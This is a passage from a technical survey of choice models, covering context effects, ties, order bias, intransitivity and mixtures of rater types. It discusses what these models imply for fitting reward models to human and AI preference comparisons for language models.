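The encyclopedia entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews. The traveller considers these aspects in a fixed order of importance, whereas in Tversky's model the order is random, so the model yields choice probabilities.

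Suppose the two single-sentence answers share the aspect "short", the bouncing balls have the aspect "easy to follow", and the two aspects have equal weight. Half the time the rater picks "short" first, eliminates the bouncing balls and chooses between the duplicates at random. The shares are again 25, 25 and 50 per cent. If no two options shared an aspect, the model would reduce to Luce's.

For a pair of options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks matter:

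P(x over y) = u(x not y) / (u(x not y) + u(y not x))

where u is the total weight of those aspects. This resolves Savage's story of the bicycle and the pony. Let the bicycle and the pony each have aspects of their own worth 1, and let the bell be worth 0.01. The bicycle with a bell then beats the plain bicycle every time but beats the pony only 50.2 per cent of the time. No single scale can reproduce this, because the two bicycles would have to be infinitely far apart while both stayed close to the pony. Huber and colleagues point out that the same contradiction arises whenever one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in one, and a third option does not.

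### Attraction and compromise

Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, and Huber and colleagues set out to show that people's choices can violate regularity. They asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the decoy, but the competitor does not, because the decoy is cheaper.

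Adding a decoy increased the share of students choosing the target, the option that dominated the decoy, in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. This is called the attraction effect, and it should not occur if people choose consistently. About 2 per cent of choices went to the decoy. The target gained 13 points when the decoy was especially weak on the attribute where the target was already weaker, and 4 points when the decoy lay between the target and the competitor on the other attribute. When 93 of the students repeated the choices two weeks later without decoys, the target's share was 53 per cent, compared with 56 per cent with the decoy. This effect was much smaller, possibly because many students repeated their earlier choices.

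Huber and colleagues suggested several explanations. A very poor decoy widens the range of quality, which may make the difference between the two main options look smaller. People might also compare the options in pairs and count wins, so the decoy would give the target an easy win. *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, a 2026 theoretical paper, notes that no mixture of rankings can produce the effect, because all such mixtures satisfy regularity.

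Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A middle option is easy to defend, so an option should be chosen more often when it is the middle one. This is called the compromise effect. Simonson asked 372 students to choose from sets of products such as calculators, where more functions came with a higher risk of repair. The calculator with 16 functions got 48 per cent of the choices when it was the middle option and 26 per cent when it was not. Across 11 such comparisons, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points on average.

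One of Simonson's tests is important for paired comparison because students could choose from only two options. They chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. Some students also saw a third battery that they could not choose. The 12-hour battery got 66 per cent of the choices when the third battery made it the middle one, and 40 per cent when it was not the middle one. Reading several other answers to a prompt might similarly influence a rater who then chooses between two.

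Simonson also told half the students that classmates would evaluate their choices. This strengthened the attraction effect but did not significantly change the compromise effect in the main study. Raters whose supervisors review their decisions are in a similar position.

The attraction and compromise effects probably need different explanations. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses a rule that adds up an option's ranks on its attributes, using fixed weights. The rule can produce the attraction effect, but it cannot make a compromise the most popular choice. If three options earn 3, 2 or 1 points for their rank on each of two attributes, and the weights sum to one, the middle option scores 2 because it ranks second on both. The two extreme options average 2, so at least one of them scores at least 2.

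### Failed replications

In 2014 two papers questioned how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 experiments in which people tasted or saw at least one attribute, or read a description of it without numbers. In one, people sampled cherry and grape drinks, with or without a watered-down grape drink as a decoy. The share choosing the target, normal grape, fell from 53 to 39 per cent when the decoy was present. None of the 19 experiments showed an attraction effect. On average the target lost 6 percentage points, about as many as the decoy took, which looks more like a similarity effect.

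They then changed only how they presented the information. In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy offering a 28 per cent chance of $30. When people saw the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 per cent. When they saw them as shaded parts of a wheel, the share rose only from 34 to 35 per cent. Tversky had used similar discs to make cycles more likely, so a format that encourages one kind of departure from a scale may suppress another.

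Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, across 23 product classes, and got 11 reliable results. The effect was much smaller when they used pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions. Frederick and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had described quality in both words and numbers. They replicated the effect with the original materials, but it disappeared when they removed the numbers.

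Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the attraction effect depends on people noticing that one option dominates another and having no firm preference between the two main options. Others disputed the distinction between numerical and perceptual stimuli. Trueblood and colleagues had reported context effects in simple perceptual decisions in *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), although Frederick and colleagues could not replicate their attraction effect. Brendl and colleagues distinguish visual attributes that vary in quantity from those that vary in quality in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023). Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling showed in 2018 that changing the layout of the display can reverse the effect.

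Answers from a language model are verbal and have many attributes, and one rarely obviously dominates another. These experiments therefore suggest that attraction effects among answers would usually be small. They might be larger when a list includes an answer that copies another and adds an obvious mistake. Similarity effects seem more likely, since they require only that some answers resemble each other.

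### Choosing, pricing and rating

The three context effects require a third option that the person can see or remember, but the form of the question can change preferences even when there are only two options.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also asked for a price for each bet. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, which is called a preference reversal. 73 per cent of participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little for the chance of losing, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

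In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) compared six procedures for evaluating gambles, including attractiveness ratings, buying prices and strength-of-preference judgments. The procedures gave systematically different rankings of the same gambles, even when people could earn money by ranking them identically. The researchers attribute this to people using different strategies for different tasks. Developers who collect both ratings and comparisons of the same answers should therefore expect some disagreement that more data will not remove.

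Christopher Hsee found that showing people two options separately instead of together can be enough to reverse which one they value more. In an experiment published in 1996, he asked people how much they would offer for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Those who saw only one could tell whether its cover was torn, but few would have known whether 10,000 entries was a lot without another dictionary to compare it with.

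Raters usually see two answers side by side, while most users see one. Raters may easily notice that one answer is less complete than the other, but a user who sees only that answer does not know what it left out. A reward model could predict raters' comparisons perfectly and still give such differences more weight than users would.

### Order and ties

People may also favour the first or second of two options regardless of content. The usual correction adds a constant γ to the Bradley–Terry model for the option in first position:

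P(B over A, B shown first) = σ(r(B) − r(A) + γ)

When B comes second, the sign of γ changes. If the true gap is 1 and γ is 0.5, B wins 82 per cent of the time in first position and 62 per cent in second. Randomising the order prevents position from favouring either answer, but the estimated gap is still slightly too small. B wins 72 per cent of the time overall, so a statistical model without γ estimates the gap as 0.94. If a developer always showed a new model's answer first, γ would be added in full to that model's estimated score, and two equally good answers would appear half a unit apart.

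The order in which options are presented can strongly affect AI judges. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) asked five language models to compare the options in multiple-choice exam questions, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4o changed its choice in about a third of pairs, and the most consistent model did so in about a sixth. These were 2024 models, and the results are not evidence of how human raters behave.

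A rater who finds two answers equally good has to break the tie if the interface offers no neutral option. Two extensions of Bradley–Terry allow ties instead. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η:

P(B wins) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − η)
P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − η)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The statistician Roger Davidson, who is not the Davidson of Davidson and Marschak, proposed another model in 1970. If p(A) and p(B) are the strengths of the two answers, the probabilities of a win for B, a tie and a win for A are in the ratio

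p(B) : ν√(p(A)p(B)) : p(A)

where ν sets how common ties are. The table shows both models for answers with a score gap of 1, with η and ν chosen so that equally good answers tie a third of the time.

| Model | B wins | Tie | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties allowed | 73.1% | none | 26.9% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Davidson | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Under Davidson's model, a developer can discard ties without changing the scores, because the odds of B winning rather than A are the same as in Bradley–Terry. Under Rao–Kupper, discarding ties would increase the score gap from 1 to 1.31.

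The effect of forcing a choice depends on how raters break ties. If raters follow Davidson's model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie, B wins 66 per cent of the time and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.66. But people may not break ties at random. Simonson cites a finding by Slovic that people choosing between two equally valued options tend to take the one that is better on the more important attribute. If raters consistently did this with two equally good answers, the model would give the answers very different scores.

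### Lists of answers and perverse incentives

Raters can give more information per prompt by choosing a favourite from a longer list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that Luce's model, when fitted to such choices, can give higher scores to the answers that most people like less. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want one style of answer, 40 per cent want another, and nobody cares about differences within a style. If a list contains two answers in the majority's style and one in the minority's, the majority splits its choices and the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The fitted model then scores the minority's style 0.29 higher than the majority's. With one answer in each style, it would score the majority's style 0.41 higher.

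Xu and colleagues derive the general condition. With equal scores, Luce's model predicts that raters choose each style as often as it appears in the list. If raters choose a style less often than that, it gets the lower score. The majority's style therefore loses when the majority's share of the raters is smaller than

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

where n is the length of the list and ζ is the probability that the policy writes in the majority's style. F is the average share of that style in lists that contain both. For pairs it is always one half, so the majority wins. If ζ is 80 per cent, F is 60 per cent for lists of three and 66 per cent for lists of four, and it approaches 80 per cent for long lists. The incentive is perverse because the more often a policy already writes what most raters want, the more easily training can turn it away from that style. Direct preference optimisation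 has the same problem.

Some other training methods can go wrong even with paired comparisons. Inclusive learning, a method meant to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of an answer as its reward. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one style of answer to another, each answer in the preferred style should be 1.5 times as probable as each answer in the other. If each style has ten possible answers, the policy uses the preferred style 60 per cent of the time, as intended, but if the preferred style has ten and the other has 100, that share falls to 13 per cent. Since there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers.

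They also tested list choices with a real reward model and a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied fuller ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. When trained on pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When trained on lists with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50 per cent. The experiment shows that the fitting method has a fault when raters have these preferences, but it is not evidence that human raters have them.

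Recording the favourite as the winner against each other answer in the list would not help. In 70 per cent of lists, a GPT-4 answer would beat GPT-3.5's answer once, but in the other 30 per cent, GPT-3.5's answer would beat three from GPT-4. Every 100 lists would therefore give 90 wins for GPT-3.5 and 70 for GPT-4. Asking raters to rank all four answers would solve this. Each ranking would yield three comparisons between the two models, and GPT-4 would win 70 per cent of them.

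A rater who ranks a list sees all the answers at once, so the context effects could still occur. AI judges, at least, often reorder the remaining options when one is removed. Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity of rankings before and after a removal, with 100 meaning no change. GPT-4o scored about 80 when they removed a wrong answer and 66 when they removed the right one.

*DeepHalo* (2026) describes a neural network that models such effects explicitly by scoring each option as a base value plus adjustments for the other options present. A decoy raises the score of the option that dominates it, and a similar option lowers the score of the option it resembles. The adjustments cannot be separated from the base values using pairs alone, because each pair has its own adjustments, which can reproduce any set of choice probabilities whatever the base values are. Estimating the adjustments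 requires choices from sets of different sizes.

Fitting a reward to pairs can also create something like an attraction effect that no rater shows. In the earlier example of five raters, z scores higher than x when raters compare only those two, but enough comparisons with y put x ahead, so y acts as a decoy for x. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same reversal in simulated training. The policy almost always chose the majority's favourite when the data contained two options, but almost always chose the other of those two when the data included a third.

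## Models with several dimensions fitted to comparison data

One answer may be more precise than another but harder to follow. Since the 1950s, psychometricians have represented such differences by giving each option a number for each dimension and modelling how people combine these numbers. A model with several dimensions can still produce a ranking, but majority choices can also form a cycle, depending on how each person combines the dimensions and how priorities vary between people.

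### Comparing one quality at a time

Suppose three answers to a prompt have the following grades for exactness, fullness and ease of reading.

| Answer | Exactness | Fullness | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Tversky distinguished two ways of choosing between such options. A person can add up each answer's qualities and compare the totals. Or the person can take one quality at a time, judge how big an advantage one answer has over the other, and add up these judgments. Tversky called the second method the additive difference model. The person chooses x over y when

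φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0

where uᵢ is the subjective value of an answer on dimension i, and φᵢ is a continuous increasing function that turns a difference into an advantage. Tversky also required φ(−δ) = −φ(δ), so that an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y.

If every φ multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum equals a total for x minus a total for y, and the two methods agree. With equal constants, all three answers in the table tie. If φ instead squares each difference and keeps its sign, large differences count more than proportionally. The differences between a and b are 2, −1 and −1, so the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a wins. By the same arithmetic, b beats c and c beats a, which completes a cycle. If φ takes square roots instead, again keeping the sign, the sum for a and b is 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59. All three choices then reverse, which gives the opposite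 cycle.

Tversky proved that the model is transitive only in special cases:

- With one dimension, it is always transitive.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t, so that the two functions differ only in their units.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every φ is linear.

In the two-dimensional case, a person who meets the condition chooses x when φ₂(tδ₁) is greater than φ₂(−δ₂). Because φ₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when tδ₁ + δ₂ is positive, so the person chooses as if adding up totals. The requirement is stricter with three dimensions. In the table, two one-point disadvantages have to offset a two-point advantage exactly, and they do not if φ is curved. The theorem concerns all the options that the dimensions allow, so a particular small set of options may still show no cycle.

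Tversky gave the example of someone about to buy a car for $2,089. Power steering, a radio and power brakes each seem worth their small extra cost, and the buyer ends up with a car for $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the original car, because $504 is too much for all the accessories together. This reversal can happen when small differences in price count for less than their share of a large one. The lexicographic semiorder is the extreme case, in which φ is zero for small differences and the buyer ignores them.

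Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simple version of the model to choices between Tversky's gambles. They modelled the log-odds of choosing the higher payoff as a linear function, α + βd, of the number of steps d between the two gambles, because the gambles are equally spaced. For the first student in Tversky's experiment, their fitted probabilities correspond to an α of about 2.52 and a β of about −0.98.

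| Steps apart | Chose higher payoff | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Two numbers describe the ten choice probabilities quite well. A Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores would require α to be zero, so the log-odds would never change sign. Here they change sign at about 2.6 steps, and five of the ten sets of three gambles form cycles. Two numbers are enough only because the gambles are equally spaced, unlike answers to a prompt.

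### Ideal points

An option can have too much of some qualities. Around 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal point and chooses whichever option is closer to it. For example, someone whose ideal length is 200 words prefers an answer of 250 words to one of 100 or 600.

Raters whose ideal length is above 175 words all choose a 250-word answer over a 100-word one. The majority therefore always agrees with the median rater, whose ideal has as many others below it as above it. This means majority choices cannot form a cycle, however the ideals are distributed. A scalar reward can represent the median rater's ranking if it rises with length up to that rater's ideal and then falls.

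With two or more dimensions there is generally no median rater of this kind. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, in *The wandering ideal point model*, assumed that the ideal point varies, and proved that the resulting choice probabilities satisfy moderate but not necessarily strong stochastic transitivity. If the ideal point is normally distributed with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the probability of choosing x over y is

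Φ( (|m − y|² − |m − x|²) / (2√((x − y)ᵀΣ(x − y))) )

The option closer to the average ideal therefore wins at least half the time. The formula divides the difference between two options' scores by a distance between the options, which is He and Natenzon's form for moderate transitivity.

### Wandering vectors

The wandering vector model assumes that more of each quality is better, but that the weights people give to the qualities vary. De Soete and Carroll (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Method for Fitting the Wandering Vector Model*, developed a way to estimate it from paired comparisons. Each option is a list of coordinates. For each choice, the person draws a list of weights w from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ, and chooses x over y if the weighted sum of the differences, w·(x − y), is positive. This sum is also normally distributed, so

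P(x over y) = Φ( m·(x − y) / √((x − y)ᵀΣ(x − y)) )

Weak stochastic transitivity follows. A normal variable is positive at least half the time exactly when its mean is not negative, so x beats y at least half the time exactly when the weighted total m·x is at least m·y. If m·x ≥ m·y and m·y ≥ m·z, then m·x ≥ m·z, so x beats z at least half the time.

The same probabilities can violate strong transitivity. Suppose the weights for exactness and ease are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Answer x is half a point better than y on both qualities. Answer z is three points more exact than y and three points harder to read. Then x beats y 92 per cent of the time and y beats z half the time, but x beats z only 59 per cent of the time. As with the bicycle and the pony, a small improvement affects the choice much less when the options are very different.

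These results depend on the shape of the distribution of weights. If a third of raters care only about exactness, a third only about fullness and a third only about ease, their rankings of the three answers in the table are a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. A majority then prefers b to a, a to c, and c to b, which is Condorcet's paradox again. If the weights were normally distributed with the same average, every pair would split evenly. Each group votes for the answer that is better on its chosen quality, however small the difference, so the vote works like an additive difference model in which φ keeps only the sign of each difference.

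Developers therefore need not abandon a ranking just because raters weigh qualities differently. If the weights cluster around one typical set of priorities and their distribution is symmetric, as a normal distribution is, the answer with the higher average total wins. If raters form separate clusters, such a ranking may be impossible.

### Differences between people and between pairs

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analysed the choices of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who said which of two universities they would prefer for a stay abroad. Of the six universities in the study, London was the most popular, followed by Paris. A single Thurstone scale that allows for ties predicts that 61 per cent of students prefer London to Paris and 28 per cent prefer Paris to London.

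Adding the students' languages and fields of study to the model changed these predictions considerably. For a student with good English who was not studying management, the fitted coefficients give a 78 per cent chance of preferring London. If the student also had good French, the chance falls to 55 per cent. Cattelan points out that a characteristic of the person judging can enter the model only if it affects some options more than others. If older raters liked every answer more by the same amount, the effect would cancel in each comparison.

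When the relevant characteristics are unknown, psychometricians use random effects, which are quantities that vary from person to person according to an estimated distribution. A person's liking for each option can be one such quantity. Tsai and Böckenholt added others that belong to pairs. In the version that Cattelan describes, a person compares a with b by the value

Z(a,b) = T(a) − T(b) + V(a|b) − V(b|a)

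and chooses a if Z is positive. T(a) is how much the person likes a in general, and V(a|b) is how that liking changes when b is the alternative. If we add Z(a,b), Z(b,c) and Z(c,a), all the T terms cancel. A person whose three values are all positive has a cycle, and only the V terms can produce it.

Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, introduced this approach to relax the common assumptions that a person's judgments are independent, that an option has the same value in every trial, and that variability specific to each pair can explain intransitive choices. They used it to model both transitive and intransitive preferences in a replication of Tversky's gamble experiment. Ranyard and colleagues left this replication out of their own comparison because it used only the first four gambles and the choices had no real consequences. Tsai and Böckenholt's later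 paper, *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, extended the approach to choices between rewards at different times. It treats independent random error as a special case of a model that also allows systematic changes in an option's value.

In Cattelan's version, the V terms are normally distributed and average zero across people. The average of Z(a,b) is then the difference between the average likings for a and b, so majorities in the whole population still satisfy weak transitivity. The model can describe individuals with cyclic preferences, but their cycles run in different directions and cancel out.

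The extra detail is hard to estimate because comparisons depend only on how much the difference between two values varies. Cattelan gives two sets of assumptions about three options that lead to identical choices. In one, the values are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and two pairs of values are correlated. In both, every difference has a variance of 2. In general, a covariance matrix for n options has n more entries than there are pairs, so researchers must fix some entries by convention. Cattelan found no published results on which conventions would be sufficient once the V terms are included. Tsai and Böckenholt avoided the problem by describing all the V terms with very few parameters.

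### Splitting log-odds into a ranking and a remainder

Another approach, which doesn't assume what the dimensions are, starts by splitting the log-odds into score differences and a cyclic part. This split is called a combinatorial Hodge decomposition. An option's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. The cyclic part is what is left of the log-odds after subtracting the score differences.

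Suppose the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.5 for a over c. The scores are then (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for a, (−1 + 1)/3 = 0 for b and (−0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.5 for c. The table lists the pairs around the loop from a to b to c and back to a, so the last pair is c over a and its sign is reversed.

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
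| b over c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c over a | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The cyclic part is the same for every pair in the loop and equals a third of the sum around it, (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The products of the two parts for each pair sum to zero, so the sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared log-odds. The cyclic part accounts for 0.75 of that 2.25, or a third.

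Yet, as with the three rectangles, there is no majority cycle. Raters choose a over b 73 per cent of the time, b over c 73 per cent of the time, and a over c 62 per cent of the time, so the ranking a, b, c agrees with the majority on every pair. If raters split evenly between a and c, the cyclic part would account for two-thirds of the total, but there would be a majority cycle only if most raters preferred c to a. A report that preferences are "one-third cyclic" therefore does not mean that a third of raters, or a third of prompts, have cyclic preferences.

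In this example, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives the same scores, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. It predicts 62 per cent for the first two pairs and 73 per cent for the third. In general the two sets of scores differ, because the decomposition is calculated from log-odds, while the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to choices.

Real comparisons also contain sampling noise, which produces a cyclic part even when the true choice probabilities follow Bradley–Terry exactly. With ten options, nine independent numbers describe the scores and 36 describe the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues built a Bayesian model whose prior pulls most cyclic effects towards zero but leaves an effect large if the data strongly support it. The model can also attribute some of the scores and some of the cycles to known characteristics of a pair.

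The model was tested on simulated data with ten options and 20 comparisons for each pair. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true log-odds 92 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. The simulated data came from the model itself and always included a cyclic part, so the test shows how inaccurate the intervals can be when a model ignores cycles that exist, but gives little evidence of how often cycles occur.

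The real data came from animals, and the first dataset covers 10,693 fights among ten canaries between June 1936 and March 1937. There were five males and five females, and each female had a mate in the group. On average, 57 per cent of the squared log-odds was transitive and 43 per cent cyclic, and every sample from the fitted distribution violated weak stochastic transitivity. In one cycle, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her.

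The birds' sexes and whether they were mates explained much of the pattern. Males generally beat females, with an estimated effect of 1.77 on the log-odds, but being mates shifted the log-odds by 1.94 in the female's favour. Whether two birds are mates is a property of the pair, so scores for individual birds cannot represent it. Sex and mating accounted for 82 per cent of the transitive part but only 34 per cent of the cyclic part. Some of the rest may reflect change over time, since dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season and the analysis pooled all the fights.

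The second dataset, 503 encounters among nine adult guanacos, gave a less clear result. The probability that the group satisfied weak transitivity was 0.63, so the data were compatible with a ranking but did not establish one. The only male was still ranked last with high confidence. Neither dataset measures how cyclic raters' judgments are, but the method would work equally well on repeated comparisons of a fixed set of answers. It would need comparisons for every pair, since the log-odds of a missing pair would come from the model's assumptions.

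### Rewards with several attributes

Reward models can also have several dimensions. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts ratings of an answer on 19 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and safety. A small network reads the prompt and chooses a weight for each attribute, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. The reward is the weighted sum:

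r(y) = w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

This weighted sum again gives each answer a single number. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so weights that depend only on the prompt are fixed within every comparison. In the example of three answers, weights of 0.5 for exactness, 0.3 for fullness and 0.2 for ease give totals of 2.3 for a, 1.8 for b and 1.9 for c. Other weights would give other rankings, but none could reproduce the cycle among the three groups. A more complicated formula could not reproduce it either if it scored each answer separately.

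Separate attributes are useful for other reasons. A developer can see why an answer scored well, reduce the weight on verbosity without collecting new comparisons, or use different weights for different users. Only the last departs from a single reward, because it gives each group of users its own. A model can represent cycles in one person's preferences only if its weights depend on both answers being compared, or if it treats large and small differences in an attribute differently, as Tversky's does.

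Researchers have also used Thurstone's general law to rank chatbots. In 2024, Siavash Ameli and colleagues fitted a Thurstone-type model to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They estimated a score for each chatbot and covariances between chatbots. The model can therefore violate strong transitivity, but the chatbot with the higher score still has the better chance in every pair. The identification problem that Cattelan describes applies here too. Researchers can estimate from the votes how variable the contest between two chatbots is, but each individual covariance depends partly on the conventions used to fix it.

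### Types of rater

Another way to extend a reward model is to assume that there are several types of rater, each with its own scalar reward. If type k makes up a share qₖ of raters and gives answers the scores rₖ, then

P(x over y) = q₁σ(r₁(x) − r₁(y)) + … + qₙσ(rₙ(x) − rₙ(y))

Subtracting one half from both sides turns this into Tversky's additive difference model, with types of rater in place of dimensions and φₖ(δ) = qₖ(σ(δ) − ½). His theorem therefore applies to majorities in a mixed population. Because σ is curved, three or more types produce a majority cycle for some combinations of scores. Two types of equal size never produce one, because their functions φ are identical.

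Two types of rater in unequal numbers can produce a cycle in the pooled preferences, even if every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give answers a, b and c scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40 per cent give them 0, 2 and 4. Then b beats a 51.4 per cent of the time, c beats b 51.4 per cent of the time, and a beats c 53.6 per cent of the time. The smaller group decides the first two comparisons because its preferences are stronger. Between a and c, both groups have strong preferences, so the larger group decides the result.

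It may be impossible to discover such types from pairwise comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In another population, half rank them a, c, b and half b, c, a. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so no number of separate comparisons could tell them apart.

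The difference matters to a developer because b is a natural compromise in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, but not in the second, where half the raters like it best and half like it least. Asking raters for their favourite of the three would show which population they belong to, since nobody in the first would choose b and nobody in the second would choose c.

A developer can learn more from pairwise comparisons by recording who made them. In the first population, a rater who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while in the second, a rater who prefers a to b prefers c to b. Two judgments from the same person are enough to distinguish these cases, and a consistent rater who judges all three pairs has in effect ranked the three options. The obstacle in this example is therefore the lack of linked judgments from the same rater, which occurs when each rater judges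 only one pair or the dataset omits the raters' identities.

Cattelan describes two ways of grouping people. One estimates hidden classes from their choices. The other, which Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis proposed in 2011, repeatedly splits people by recorded characteristics and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group. Cattelan expects hidden classes to work better when the data lack an important characteristic.

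Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of direct preference optimisation that uses hidden types of rater and relies on expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, given the current models of the types. The second refits each type's model, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to it. When each rater has made many judgments, the procedure can separate people who consistently want short answers from those who want full ones. If each rater has made only one, it will still return types, but a different starting point may produce different types that fit the data equally well.

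## What preference data collected for language models show

Preference data sets for training language models usually contain one pair of answers per prompt, and often only one judgment of that pair. They therefore cannot show cyclic preferences or whether a rater would make the same choice again. A few researchers have collected several judgments of each pair or asked the same people twice, and many more have tested AI judges.

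### Agreement between raters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters judged each pair of answers. They chose one of six degrees of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and could not declare a tie. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

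They then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs for which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.88. Since raters could not declare a tie, an average near zero means they disagreed about which answer was better. The high final figure therefore results largely from the selection. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining 7,118 pairs will tend to exaggerate the gaps between scores, because the most closely matched pairs are missing.

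Agreement varies greatly between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.97. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people compared replies to someone in emotional distress, with a kappa of 0.67. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, cite much lower agreement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, where two raters agreed 65.7 per cent of the time. If every pair of answers divided raters in the same proportion, that rate would imply a 78 to 22 split, or a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.3.

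In many disagreements, one rater prefers an answer and the other declares a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs and could declare ties. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others, and among the remaining five, 63 per cent of disagreements were of this kind. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a similar pattern for research ideas written by AI. Human raters gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time, but they chose opposite sides in only 10 per cent of cases.

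### Scores and comparisons

The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference also scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between two answers' scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. But when two answers had equal scores, raters preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases, mostly because a five-point scale cannot record small differences. Reward models trained on the scores and on the comparisons scored 93.0 and 92.7 per cent respectively on a standard test.

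In an earlier study, published in 2023, Hritik Bansal and colleagues found much more conflict between ratings and direct comparisons, which implied different preferences about 60 per cent of the time for both human and AI judges. The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference saw both answers while scoring, which probably made their scores more consistent with their choices.

### The same rater asked twice

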